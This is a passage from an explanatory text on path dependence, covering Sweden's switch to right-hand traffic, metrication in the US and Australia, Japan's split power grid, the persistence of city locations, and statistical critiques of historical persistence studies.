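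An effect of 30 per cent seems too large. It would mean that Sweden would have had about 1,800 road deaths in 1968 if everyone had stayed on the left. That is a rise of 37 per cent in two years, when the number had hardly changed since 1964. Growing traffic could explain some of that rise but surely not all of it. A smaller benefit is quite believable, since overtaking is easier when the driver can see past the car in front.

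Sweden's delay is a better candidate for remediable lock-in than anything in the history of the keyboard. Experts recommended switching to driving on the right in 1935, when it was cheap, and warned that it would become expensive. The case is not certain, because few people drove across the border in the 1930s and the gains would have been smaller then. Swedish voters also clearly preferred the left before the change, but nearly two months after it, 57 per cent of people polled were in favour and 20 per cent were against.

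### Going metric by choice and by timetable

The United States had no equivalent of Sweden's commission. In 1975 President Gerald Ford signed the Metric Conversion Act, which created a 17-member Metric Board to coordinate a voluntary change, according to *The United States Metric Board (USMB)*, a history published by the US Metric Association, which campaigns for the metric system. The Board had no power to make anyone convert and, by the association's account, did not start operating until 1978.

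Most Americans ignored the U.S. Metric Board. According to NIST, the federal agency for measurement standards, the Board told Congress in 1981 that it lacked the clear mandate needed to convert the country. The government abolished the Board in autumn 1982, partly to save money. In 1988 Congress told federal agencies to plan their own move to metric units. NIST notes that Congress had considered requiring a national change several times but had always decided against it.

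Much of American life went metric anyway. Scientists and doctors use metric units, and the car industry moved to metric parts because it buys and sells around the world. Soft drinks come in two-litre bottles. Even the inch has been defined as exactly 25.4 millimetres since 1959. Wine and spirits are the most useful example, because the federal government ordered producers to adopt metric bottle sizes by 1980, and they did. A legal deadline worked for this small industry, although efforts to persuade the country to convert voluntarily had failed.

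Road signs, building timber and recipes stayed in customary units. Gary Carver, who ran NIST's metric programme, complained that the country had settled into a "dual-system comfort zone". People can live with two systems because converting between them is easy. A label can give a weight in both ounces and grams, and anyone with a phone can convert other measurements. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software produced figures in pound-force seconds and another team's software treated them as newton-seconds. But such accidents are too rare to persuade a carpenter to replace his tools.

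Australia started from much the same position. Its Metric Conversion Act of 1970 also set up a board, which worked with each industry to draw up a plan. But here the plans had dates, and the authorities backed them. Weather forecasts moved to Celsius in September 1972, and workers changed road signs across the country in July 1974. State governments withdrew the old units from most commercial use, so shopkeepers could not keep selling by the pound indefinitely. By 1981 the work was largely complete, and the government closed the board.

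Australia gave no general compensation, and businesses mostly had to absorb their own costs. Its experience shows that a country can change its everyday units within about ten years without switching everything on the same day. However, Australia had stronger reasons to change than the United States, since it was a smaller economy and most of its trading partners were already metric or becoming so. The comparison therefore does not show that deadlines alone would have worked in America.

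### Japan's two grids

Japan's division began with two equipment purchases. In the mid-1890s Tokyo's electricity company bought generators from the German firm AEG that produced current at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. Osaka's company bought 60-hertz machines from General Electric in the United States. The difference mattered little while each network served one city. As the networks spread, eastern Japan became a 50-hertz region and western Japan a 60-hertz one, with the border running across the middle of the main island.

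Engineers can't connect the two grids directly. All the generators on an alternating-current grid have to turn in step, and those built for 50 hertz can't stay synchronized with those built for 60. Power can pass between the grids only through converter stations, which change it to direct current and then back to alternating current at the other frequency.

In March 2011 the converter stations could carry only about 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March shut down the Fukushima plants and many other power stations in the east. A few days later Tokyo's utility, TEPCO, expected a peak demand of about 41 gigawatts and had about 31 gigawatts to meet it. The converters could fill at most a tenth of that gap, however much spare power the western utilities had. TEPCO cut off power to districts in turn for about two weeks, and in the summer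 the government ordered large users in the east to reduce their peak demand by 15 per cent.

The different frequencies were only part of the problem. Even with a single frequency, sending 10 gigawatts from west to east would have needed many more power lines across the mountains, and Japan's regional utilities had never built strong connections with one another. A shared frequency would have made such lines cheaper and more attractive to build, but nobody can say how many the utilities would have built.

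Since then Japan has kept both frequencies and added converters between them. Their total capacity rose to 1.2 gigawatts in 2013 and to 2.1 gigawatts in 2021, when a new link opened between the central regions of Hida and Shinano. Work on another 0.9 gigawatts, which would bring the total to 3, is under way and planned to finish in the fiscal year ending in March 2028. The 2021 expansion and the current one each cost between 100 and 200 billion yen.

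Moving the whole country to one frequency would cost far more. A 2012 study for Japan's economy ministry estimated the cost at around 10 trillion yen for the power companies alone, excluding their customers' equipment. Even at 200 billion yen for each 0.9 gigawatts, 10 trillion yen would pay for about 45 gigawatts of converters, more than four times the shortage of March 2011. On these figures, Japan is right to keep two frequencies, even though nobody designing the grid today would choose two.

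A good converter reduces the losses from incompatibility, which weakens the case for paying to adopt a common standard. The Southern hoists did little to weaken that case, because every extra carload added labour and delay, so costs grew with trade. Japan's converters work well in normal times because most power stays on its own side of the frequency border. But the companies built them for ordinary trade in electricity, and nobody noticed how small they were until half the country needed emergency power.

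### What the cases have in common

Supporters of a new standard often hope that setting a fixed date will bring about the change, but these cases also differed in who could compel whom, who paid, how many people had to act, and how much equipment was already in place.

| Case | Date | Compulsion | Who paid | Who had to act | What was already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railways | One for the region | None by law | Each company | The railway companies | About 13,000 miles of track |
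| Sweden | One for the country | National law | Vehicle owners, mainly through a tax | 8 million people | 2 million vehicles and the whole road system |
| US metrication | None for the country | Only in a few areas | Whoever converted | The whole economy | Tools, signs and habits |
| Australian metrication | One for each change | Partly legal | Whoever converted | The whole economy | Tools, signs and habits |
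| Japan's grids | None | None | Electricity users, for converters | The utilities and all their customers | Every generator and much customer equipment |

Three of the five cases set a date for the switch, and all three succeeded. But a date works only if people believe it. Swedes believed theirs because parliament had passed a law and they could see new signs going up. A credible date is partly a sign that the argument over whether to switch has already been settled. The American Metric Board could have named any date without much effect.

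Legal compulsion matters more when more people have to change. The Southern railways did not need a law because there were few enough of them to meet in one hotel, and each could expect to gain. Their cartel could also refuse through traffic to railways that would not join, which must have helped. Eight million Swedes could not have privately agreed to drive on the other side of the road, and in 1955 most of them did not want to. But having only a few companies is not enough. Japan has only about ten large regional utilities, and they have never unified their frequencies because the cost would be enormous.

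Paying people to convert made less difference than one might expect. Sweden reimbursed most of the cost and Australia very little, yet both completed the change. It may matter more that nobody who loses from the change can block it. Steamship companies in the Southern cartel lost traffic on the shorter routes when the railways converted, but they could not stop the railways from moving their own track.

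A larger installed base makes a standard more expensive to change, but it did not decide whether countries switched. The estimated cost of Sweden's switch to driving on the right rose almost fortyfold between 1943 and 1967, and Sweden still went ahead because the gains from matching its neighbours had grown too. Britain had far less to gain, since its only land border is with Ireland, where people also drive on the left.

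The clearest difference between the cases is how well people could manage without changing. Drivers on the same road can't follow different rules about which side to use, and the hoists were slow and costly, so Sweden and the South had a strong reason to complete the change. Labels in two units cost almost nothing, and Japan can buy as much conversion as it is willing to pay for. Australia is the exception. Its people could have lived with two sets of units, as Americans do, but the country completed the change because governments removed that option. Five well-known cases can't prove a general rule, especially since the successes are famous partly because they were so dramatic.

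A country needs to switch everyone on a single date only if the old and new standards can't work side by side. Any mistake then affects the whole country at once, so the railways practised on quiet branch lines, where a failure would have delayed few trains. Sweden could not rehearse on real roads and relied on simulators, lower speed limits and volunteers at the crossings. If the two standards can coexist, people can change one piece at a time, as websites did with the text encoding UTF-8. However, the American experience with metric units suggests that they may also stop halfway.

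## Cities that outlast the reasons for their location

Cities often stay where they are for centuries after the original reason for the site has gone. Each household and firm decides for itself where to locate, and most want to be near the others. No parliament can set a date for moving a city, as Sweden's did for switching traffic to the other side of the road. But a city may also stay because its site is still good. To tell these explanations apart, economists have looked for places where either the original advantage or the city disappeared.

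### Towns at the rapids

In colonial Virginia, ocean-going ships could sail up the James River only as far as its falls. Tobacco growers further inland sent their crop downstream in canoe-like boats, whose crews wanted to unload as soon as they reached the ships. The falls became a place to trade, merchants and banks followed, and the settlement grew into Richmond. The falls were a portage, a place where people had to carry boats or cargo around an obstacle. Canals, locks and railways made the portage unnecessary in the nineteenth century, but the city remains.

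In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin tested whether Richmond is typical. They used the fall line, a geological boundary between the upland Piedmont and the coastal plain that runs from New Jersey to Texas. Rivers usually have their last rapids before the sea where they cross the fall line. The land changes only gradually on either side, so a site twenty or thirty miles away on the same river makes a fair comparison, with much the same climate and terrain but no need for boats to stop.

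For 53 rivers, they compared areas within 15 miles of a crossing with other areas in the same river basin. They counted every crossing as a portage, whether or not anyone had recorded trade there. If they had relied on historical records, they might have included the portages that grew into towns and missed the ones that failed.

These sites had largely lost their advantage by the early twentieth century. The average fall-line county's share of water-transport jobs along its river, including those at the seaport, fell from 13.1 per cent in 1880 to 2.6 per cent in 1930.

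People remained concentrated near the old portages. In 2000, census tracts near a portage had about three times the population density of comparable tracts, and counties near one were about two and a half times as dense as comparable counties. Satellite images showed about 1.7 times as much light at night. The paper describes these gaps as 50 to 110 per cent, but those figures are differences in logarithms, which understate gaps this large. The estimates are also fairly imprecise. The census tract data are consistent with a density ratio anywhere from about 1.6 to 6, and critics of persistence studies argue that even such ranges can be too narrow because neighbouring places resemble one another.

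The differences among the portages are more convincing than the average. Rivers that drained more land above the falls once brought more trade down to them, and a portage with a 10 per cent larger area upstream tends to be about 4 per cent denser today. The river at Augusta, Georgia, drains a large area above the falls. The next river to the south-west drains a small one, and Louisville, the town at its falls, is about a tenth of Augusta's size, although it was briefly the state capital. The Mississippi is so large that it forms no rapids where it crosses the fall line, and there is no city at that point.

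### Old buildings or a known meeting place

A portage town could survive its portage for two reasons. Houses, roads and railways built in its best years might keep people there until those structures wore out. Or people might keep choosing the town because other people live there, even if little of the old town is left.

Suppose households can get a payoff of 10 by living elsewhere. At a riverside site, the payoff starts at 12 and falls by 1 for every 10,000 residents because of crowding. A portage adds 4. A town with a portage grows to 60,000 people, where the payoff is 12 + 4 − 6 = 10, while a similar town without one stops at 20,000. Once the portage is useless, the first town has 40,000 more people than it can keep. Durable houses may slow their departure, but the town eventually shrinks to 20,000.

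Now suppose that up to a point a larger population makes a place more attractive, because it brings more customers, suppliers and employers. The payoffs without a portage might look like this:

| Residents | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 8 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

A site with 10,000 people offers less than the 10 available elsewhere, so people leave. A site with slightly more than 30,000 attracts newcomers until it has 60,000. The portage once added 4, which made even a tiny settlement worth joining. When that bonus disappears, the town settles at 60,000 and stays there, even after owners have replaced every building from the portage era. A rival site a few miles away could support a city just as well, but nobody wants to move there first.

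Bleakley and Lin found that portage towns did not decline as their old buildings and railways wore out, which is evidence against these being the reason the towns lasted. Between 1790–1870 and 1950–2000, population density near portages rose by about 58 per cent relative to the comparison counties. Some of that rise could reflect the general growth of towns at the expense of the countryside, so they also compared portages with places that had been equally dense in the late nineteenth century. The portages still ended up denser. Since about 1930 they have grown at the same rate as other places of similar density.

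Bleakley and Lin also found little evidence that old capital sustains the portage towns. If it did, the towns should have more housing and infrastructure than their populations need, at low prices. In 1990 fewer than 15 per cent of the houses in portage counties were over fifty years old, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere in the sample. After allowing for population density, there was no significant difference in the number of homes, rents, house prices, major roads or railways. The share of residents born in the same state, which they checked in case family ties were holding people in declining towns, was not unusual either.

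They therefore favour coordination on a known site, which they compare to David's account of QWERTY. This is mostly an argument by elimination, and they accept that some large asset they did not measure could still matter. The best candidate is railways, which ended the portage trade. In 1850 portage counties already had far more track than similar counties, even after allowing for population. But accounting for this track lowers the estimated effect on county density only from about 2.5 times to 2.2 times.

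These cities are not necessarily in the wrong place. Bleakley and Lin doubt that moving Richmond up or down the James would help much. River cities do flood and need expensive bridges, and Chicago is at least 30 miles from the best site for transferring cargo, though cargo transfer is no longer its main business. In most portage cities, as with the boy's hair parting, an early choice seems to persist without doing much harm.

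### Roman towns in Britain and France

The history of Roman towns shows more clearly the harm a bad location can do. Rome built similar networks of towns in Britain and in what is now France. When the western empire fell, many French towns shrank but survived under the Franks, while those in Britain stopped functioning. One archaeological estimate, based on private buildings in 16 major British towns, is that the number of occupied rooms fell by about 90 per cent between the early fourth and early fifth centuries and reached zero by the middle of the fifth. Even London and York were empty for a time. Towns in Britain began to recover only after about 600.

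Michaels and Rauch (2014), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, treat this as a natural experiment. If a town's location depends on its past, then British towns could start again on better sites while French ones could not. They set out what else might have happened:

| Assumption | French towns | British towns |
|---|---|---|
| The best sites never change | Stay on Roman sites | Return to Roman sites |
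| The best sites change, and geography matters more than an existing town | Move | Move |
| The best sites change, and an existing town matters more than geography | Stay on Roman sites | Move |

The history fits the last row best. Sixteen of the 20 largest cities in France today are near the site of a Roman town, but only three of the 20 largest in Britain are. Some of that gap is recent, because the Industrial Revolution drew people to the coalfields of northern England and the Midlands. But most of it already existed in 1700, when the figures were 16 in France and five in Britain.

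The best sites for towns had changed because transport had changed. Roman towns depended heavily on roads, which the army needed and maintained. Medieval roads were usually worse, and Norse ship designs let seagoing vessels travel up shallow rivers. By around 1300, moving goods by land in England could cost more than ten times as much as moving them by water.

About half of Roman towns had access to the sea, directly or by a navigable river, with 52 per cent in Britain and 54 per cent in France. By 1086–1200 the share of towns with access had risen to 77 per cent in Britain but slipped to 51 per cent in France. The Economic History Society's *Bad Locations* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that medieval British towns were "roughly two and a half times more likely" to have access than Roman ones. That ratio can't apply to these shares, since two and a half times 52 per cent is more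 than 100 per cent.

The larger figure seems to come from a different measure, which adjusts for how much of each country is near water. In Roman Britain, a square kilometre with water access was about twice as likely to contain a town as one without. By 1086–1200 it was six times as likely. The French ratio started higher and rose only from 4.1 to 4.6. Among the largest towns of the late fourteenth century, the two countries were about level. Britain's towns clearly moved towards the water, but this measure alone doesn't show that France's were badly placed.

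Better evidence comes from French towns without access to water transport. Medieval France had many such towns within 25 kilometres of a place that had access, whereas Britain's towns had moved away from such sites. In both countries, towns with access in 1200 grew almost 10 per cent faster per century over the next 600 years. Between 1200 and 1800, France also began digging canals, of which more than 1,880 kilometres still exist. A canal let an inland town use water transport without moving, much as a converter lets a railway keep its gauge, but it was expensive to dig and maintain.

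Michaels and Rauch calculate that if every French town with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had been given coastal access, their combined population would have been 23 to 29 per cent larger by 1800. For Britain, the figure is 2 to 6 per cent. If only the French towns within 25 kilometres of a suitable site had gained access, the increase would have been 10 to 12 per cent. This smaller estimate is more useful because it excludes towns such as Dijon, which had no suitable site nearby.

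Even the smaller estimate may be too high. Michaels and Rauch acknowledge that towns on the water may have grown faster for other reasons, and some of those towns' extra residents would presumably have come from other French towns. The abstract of the published version, *Resetting the urban network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2017), omits the estimate and concludes only that towns without water access missed opportunities to grow.

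Britain got its better sites only after about 150 years without working towns, and its towns remained considerably smaller than France's for many centuries. Few people would choose such losses to get better-placed towns. A medieval French family could have moved to the river, but it would have left behind the market, the walls and the church.

The church may have mattered most. French towns that had a bishop in the fourth century were more likely than others to survive, and those without one survived about as rarely as Roman towns in Britain. Bishops brought followers and spending, and gave people a reason to stay when the towns were weak. Roman sites stayed in use partly because of the church, which could have operated elsewhere.

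### Why bombed cities came back

The best-known evidence against path dependence in cities is Donald Davis and David Weinstein's study of the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). The bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities. Cities that had lost more people grew faster afterwards, and most were back to their former relative size within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki eventually returned to their earlier growth paths. Davis and Weinstein concluded that the geography of a site largely determines how big its city will be.

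Geography could explain the recovery. Japan is mountainous, with limited flat land near good harbours, so people rebuilding from nothing might well choose the same places. Bleakley and Lin similarly argue that settlers starting again in California would probably return to San Francisco Bay and the Central Valley. Settlers starting again along the James River would have much less reason to choose the same few miles of it.

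But history could explain the recovery too. In the example above, a town of 60,000 that loses a third of its people still offers a payoff of 11, so people come back. It would have to lose more than half to fall below the tipping point of 30,000. A city may therefore recover from a disaster because it is on the only good site, or because it is still attractive enough for people to expect each other to return.

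Davis and Weinstein (2008) later tested for tipping points in data on eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities, and rejected them. The cities had regained even the industries they had before the war. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large enough shock will move a city to a new stable state. However, bombing left intact much of what draws people to a place. Michaels and Rauch note that modern cities keep their property rights and their place in the transport network, and that national governments help to rebuild them. Roman towns in Britain lost their property rights and had no national government to rebuild them, although some of the roads between them survived.

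Temporary shocks have sometimes moved economic activity permanently. Bleakley and Lin cite work by Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011) on German airports. Berlin was the country's main air hub before the Second World War, but traffic shifted to Frankfurt when Germany was divided. It stayed there after reunification in 1990, although the reason for the move had gone. Flights are probably easier to relocate than people, but once airlines and connecting passengers use the same hub, each has a strong reason to stay.

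### Slow change and permanent change

A city that is still in its old place after a century may be stuck there, or its people and businesses may be moving away very slowly. *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy* (Allen and Donaldson, 2020) uses "persistence" for cases where the effects of a past event fade slowly and places end up where they would have been anyway. It reserves "path dependence" for cases where more than one long-run outcome is possible and the past determines which one occurs.

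A lasting advantage is hard to tell apart from one that is slowly fading. Suppose an old advantage has left one town larger than another, and the gap shrinks by 10 per cent every decade. About 35 per cent of the gap remains after a century and 12 per cent after two, so a historian could still see it clearly even though it is disappearing. The portage towns are stronger evidence of a lasting advantage, because their lead grew after the portages closed. The French evidence is less clear, because estimates of how much coastal access helped towns grow between 1200 and 2012 are too imprecise to show whether the old disadvantage of poor access still matters. Railways and motorways have also made coastal access less important.

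Allen and Donaldson fitted their model to American counties from 1800 onwards and found that small differences in early conditions could have large effects even in the long run. Nobody can observe the long run, so this result depends on how well the model measures the gains from living near other people. The result still shows that the Japanese recovery can't answer the question for every country.

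### Rebuilding on the old streets

The Great Fire of London destroyed about 13,200 houses in September 1666. Within days Christopher Wren had given the king a plan for a new city with broad, straight avenues, and John Evelyn soon produced another. London adopted neither plan. It widened some streets, cut a new route from the Guildhall towards the river and required builders to use brick or stone, but most of the new houses went up along the old streets.

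The fire burned the houses but left all claims to the land intact. Thousands of people owned or leased small plots, and many tenants still owed rent on houses that no longer existed. A new street plan would have cut across their boundaries, so somebody would have had to value each plot, compensate its holders and give them land elsewhere. The city had little money for this, and people needed homes and shops quickly. Parliament instead set up a Fire Court to decide how landlords and tenants should share the cost of rebuilding.

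Boston faced a similar choice after a fire in November 1872 destroyed 776 buildings in its business district. The city widened and straightened some streets, which required compensating the owners, but it kept most of the layout, and the buildings changed much more than the streets did. In *Creative Destruction* (2017), Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston used tax records for individual plots and found that the fire raised land values in the burned area and nearby. The total increase was comparable to the value of all the buildings that had burned.

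They attribute this mainly to the effect that neighbouring buildings have on each other. An owner who puts up a better building on a shabby street gains little from it, because tenants and customers also care about the surroundings. Before the fire, owners replaced their buildings at different times and had little reason to build much better than the building next door. The fire made them all rebuild at once. Like the Southern railways in 1886, they did better by changing together, though nobody had planned the rebuilding and the fire killed people and ruined businesses.

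Boston's owners could improve their buildings without redrawing their boundaries, so the fire is little help in judging whether the old street plan was a bad one. The same is true of London. Wren's avenues might have eased traffic, but nobody has shown that the gain would have covered the cost of buying out the owners. The survival of the streets is good evidence of lock-in, but it does little to show that keeping them was a mistake.

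Property boundaries lasted because courts kept enforcing them. In Britain after the Romans left, nobody enforced them, and the people who founded new towns could ignore the old plots. But some of what the Romans built still influenced where people lived. When Vikings raided London in the ninth century, its people moved from an undefended trading settlement into the old Roman city nearby, because the walls were still standing.

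## How well statistics can show that history persists

The research on portage towns and Roman towns belongs to a large group of papers that economists call persistence studies, which compare something about the past of a set of places with something about their present. For example, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns with medieval pogroms later gave the Nazis a larger share of their votes. Other studies link the death rates of early European settlers to property rights today, or a country's technology in 1000 BC to its income now.

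The usual tool is a regression, which fits a line through the data. The slope estimates how much the present outcome differs between places whose pasts differ by one unit. The standard error estimates how far chance would typically move the slope, and the t statistic is the slope divided by the standard error. If the past made no difference and every place were an independent observation, the t statistic would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 per cent of the time. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5. Conley and Kelly (2024) argue in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that many of these results are much weaker than they look, because places are not independent observations.

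### Why neighbouring towns count for less

Nearby places tend to resemble each other in characteristics such as climate, language and income, which is known as spatial autocorrelation. A researcher therefore learns less from ten neighbouring towns than from ten unrelated ones, just as a pollster learns less about a country from ten members of one family than from ten strangers. If the average correlation between two observations is r, the variance of the average of n observations is [1 + (n − 1) × r] times what it would be if they were independent. With 250 towns, an r of only 0.08 makes the variance about 21 times as large, so the average is about as precise as one from 12 independent towns.

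Conley and Kelly's main simulation has roughly this much autocorrelation. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each one a value for a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two variables separately, so neither influenced the other, but both varied smoothly across the map. Within each variable, the values for two towns a tenth of the square's width apart had a correlation of about 0.44. They then regressed one variable on the other, using standard errors that ignore geography, and repeated this many times.

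| Size of t statistic, ignoring its sign | Expected share if towns were independent | Share in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 5% | 38% |
| Above 3 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Above 4 | About 0.01% | 8% |

In this setting, a t statistic must exceed 4.4 to be as rare as one above 2 should be. One pair of unrelated patterns gave a t statistic of −3.8. By the textbook calculation, a result that extreme should occur once in 10,000 times, but a tenth of the simulations produced one at least as extreme.

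Kelly (2019), an earlier paper of the same name, explains why. Each variable can be pictured as a landscape, with hills where its values are high. If neighbouring places have similar values, each landscape has only a few broad hills and valleys, and those of two unrelated variables can easily line up by chance. The problem gets worse when places are bunched together, as they usually are. Kelly simulated pairs of unrelated variables on the map of historical African tribal areas, with correlations that faded out after 1,000 kilometres, about the distance across Nigeria. Almost a quarter of the pairs gave t statistics above five.

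Real geographic data also have broad trends, which the 250-town simulation left out. Northern and southern Italy differ in many ways, so almost any historical variable that changes from north to south will seem to explain their modern differences.

### Testing real history against artificial history

Researchers often check a result with a placebo test, in which they shuffle the explanatory variable at random and see how often the shuffled version does as well. This doesn't work for places. Giving Switzerland's income to Brazil and Rwanda's to Argentina destroys the resemblance between neighbours that caused the problem. Conley and Kelly's placebo test keeps that resemblance:

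1. Remove the broad geographical trends from the real historical variable.
2. Estimate how quickly the remaining resemblance between places fades with distance.
3. Generate many artificial variables with the same pattern of resemblance but no connection to the modern outcome.
4. Run the original regression again with each artificial variable in place of the real one.
5. Count how often an artificial variable produces a t statistic as large as the real one.

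The same runs also show whether a study's standard errors are too small. If they are the right size, only about 5 per cent of the artificial variables should be significant at the 5 per cent level. Conley and Kelly report a median of 27 per cent across 24 published regressions, although their figures for the individual studies give a median of about 21 per cent. The highest share was 58 per cent, in a study of Jesuit missions in South America.

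Their synthetic outcome test regresses artificial present-day outcomes on the real historical variable. Each artificial outcome combines the broad trend in the real outcome with random but smoothly varying noise, so any relationship must come from luck or a shared trend. In 14 of 30 published regressions, the original t statistic was not unusual compared with those from the artificial outcomes.

The Moran statistic is a quicker warning sign. It measures how closely the regression's error in each place resembles its errors in nearby places, such as the five nearest. If these errors are not spatially correlated, the standardised statistic usually falls between −2 and 2. Kelly found that results with low Moran statistics tended to be robust, while a high value was a reliable sign of trouble. In a study of Protestantism and literacy in nineteenth-century Germany, the statistic was still about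 12 after Conley and Kelly controlled for broad geographical patterns.

### What happened to the published findings

In a 2019 paper, Kelly examined 27 studies from four leading journals and found that only about a quarter of the results were robust. This was a harsh test, because Kelly used the leading regression from each paper without its control variables. The following year, in *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three checks for spatial trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

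Conley and Kelly later examined 30 studies, this time using regressions with the full set of controls. Adding simple geographical trends made ten of the results insignificant. They then used more flexible controls, which can follow broad patterns across a map in any direction, and calculated the standard errors from a few large regions, usually four. Only two results were still significant at the 5 per cent level. One links the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition to local income today, and the other links folklore in which tricksters get punished to present-day trust.

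Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson's study of settler deaths in 64 former colonies is among the best known of the 28 that failed. Adding just three broad geographical patterns to the analysis cut the estimated effect by more than half and reduced the t statistic from 4 to 1.5.

The other 28 findings could still be true. With only four regions, a result needs a t statistic of about 3.2 to pass, so the test can easily miss a real effect of moderate size. Whether a finding passes also depends on the method. When Conley and Kelly estimated the effects separately within each region, the Inquisition result failed, and a study of Mexican saints' days that had previously failed passed.

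Geographical controls can also remove a real effect. If settler deaths did shape colonial institutions, much of the evidence would be in the contrast between tropical and temperate countries, which the controls remove. Conley and Kelly accept that history's influence could be overwhelming or trivial, and say "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

They also analyzed 27 of the studies region by region, using simplified regressions. In 18 of them, at least one region showed an effect in the opposite direction to the overall result. That could be noise, but the economists Bisin and Moro argue that historical effects are likely to differ from place to place. If so, an average over many places may not describe any particular one well.

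### Other ways to correct the problem

In the worst cases, the resemblance between places fades so slowly with distance that hardly any part of the map is independent of the rest. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, show that the usual corrections then fail. They generated two unrelated patterns across 722 local labour markets in the United States and got a t statistic of about 4 for the relationship between them, even with standard errors that allowed for correlation within each state. They provide tests for this problem and recommend analysing the differences between nearby places instead of the original values, a method called spatial differencing.

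Suppose northern towns held about ten heresy trials each and now have an average income of 50, while southern towns held about two and have an average income of 30. Across the whole country, trials seem to predict income very well. Spatial differencing instead tests whether a town with eleven trials is richer than its neighbour with ten. If it isn't, the national link probably came from some other difference between north and south. *Accounting for Unobservable Heterogeneity in Cross Section Using Spatial First Differences* (2018) recommends comparing adjacent places because this cancels out hidden influences that neighbours share. But the method also discards the income gap between north and south as evidence, even if the trials caused it.

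Places can be alike even when they are far apart. DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues (2025), in *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation*, compared American counties on 91 measures such as income, crime and health. Modoc County, a rural part of California, was more like rural counties in North Dakota and New York than like the more populated parts of its own state. The researchers therefore use many outcomes to work out which places tend to have correlated results. In seven recent papers based on county data, their correction raised standard errors by a median of 37 per cent. An increase of that size would reduce a t statistic of 4 to 2.9, which is still significant, and one of 2.5 to 1.8, which isn't.

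The most common correction allows for correlation between places up to a chosen distance and ignores it beyond that. In *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors*, Lehner (2026) thinks this works if researchers choose the distance well. He found that standard errors are too small if the distance is either too short or too long, whereas researchers have usually picked it by judgement and assumed that longer is safer. He uses the shortest distance at which the unexplained parts of the outcome stop being correlated, which kept false positives close to 5 per cent in his simulations. His method assumes that the correlation disappears beyond some distance. Müller and Watson are concerned with cases where it doesn't, so researchers should test for those first.

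### The defence of persistence research

In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) questions the statistical critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote two of the 30 studies that Conley and Kelly later examined, including the one on the Inquisition. But he accepts that researchers often credit the wrong cause, or try many combinations of variables until one gives a significant result.

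Voth puts more trust in studies that identify a believable chain of causes. For example, Louis Putterman and David Weil found that countries with a longer history of organised states are richer today. The link became much stronger when they measured the history of people's ancestors instead of the land. The territory of the United States had no organised states until fairly recently, but most Americans descend from people who lived under them. A coincidence of geography would not obviously make the link stronger in this way, although ancestry also varies smoothly across much of the map.

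He is much more doubtful about the study of technology in 1000 BC. Technology then is a poor predictor of technology in the year 0 or 1500, so it is hard to see how it could have shaped incomes today. Conley and Kelly also cast doubt on the study, finding that once they added a simple geographical trend, chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong 83 per cent of the time.

The two sides have since moved closer together. *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2025) explains Müller and Watson's tests to other researchers and provides software for running them. Becker also co-wrote the study of Protestantism and literacy. The two sides now disagree mainly about how many findings will survive better tests.

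### Chosen cases and unknown causes

Better standard errors can't correct for the way researchers choose their cases. If someone tries 20 unrelated historical variables on a map of independent places, about one will pass a 5 per cent test by luck. With as much autocorrelation as in the 250-town simulation, seven or eight will pass, and readers may hear only about those.

Histories of technology have a similar problem. QWERTY and the standard railway gauge, for example, are famous largely because they survived. To use invented numbers, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 early technical choices last for a century, and that historians write about 20 of those 50 but only two of the other 950. About 91 per cent of the published cases will then be about choices that lasted, although only 5 per cent of all the choices did. Some bias also runs in the other direction, because a standard that lasts without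 annoying anybody attracts little attention. To estimate how often early choices last, a researcher would have to list them at the start and follow all of them, including the failures. Bleakley and Lin came close to this by counting every crossing of the fall line.

Persistence studies also tend to leave out reversals. Voth points out that China and the Islamic world once led Europe in technology, and the Caribbean sugar islands were once among the richest places on earth. Differences in national income in 1500 explain only about 20 per cent of the differences in 1998.

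Even a genuine correlation doesn't show what caused it. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found that Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages do better today on many measures, including less cheating in school maths exams. They attribute this to a lasting civic culture. But self-government may also have made those cities rich at the time, and that wealth could have sustained itself without help from culture. In the published version of *Persistence*, Voth warns against a "ritualistic invocation of cultural mechanisms" and suggests taking economic geography seriously as an alternative.

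### Judging a claim that an early choice lasted

Comparing nearby places, as Bleakley and Lin did, avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't make the places independent. Melissa Dell's study of Peru compares households on either side of the boundary of a colonial forced-labour system. When Conley and Kelly added a simple geographical trend to one of the study's main regressions, the result was no longer statistically significant. Comparisons of nearby places are more convincing when the original advantage also disappeared at a known time, as it did for Bleakley and Lin's portage towns.

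Evidence from the documented history of a standard is less vulnerable to spatial autocorrelation because it doesn't depend on a correlation between places. Historians can follow the railway gauge from one set of equipment to the next and read what engineers wrote about the cost of changing it. Such records are good evidence of how a choice lasted, but they can't show how common such persistence is.

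A reader can test most claims of this kind with a few questions:

- Is there evidence from the years in between, or only from the beginning and the end?
- Has the original reason for the choice gone, and does anyone know when?
- How many independent cases are there? Fifty towns along three rivers may be closer to three cases than to fifty.
- Does the result hold up after controls for broad geographical trends, and how often do artificial histories do as well?
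- What would it have cost people to change, and who would have had to move together?
- Could something else, such as a good harbour, explain both the past and the present?
- How did the researcher find the case, and what happened to similar choices that nobody remembers?

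## Fossil fuel energy systems

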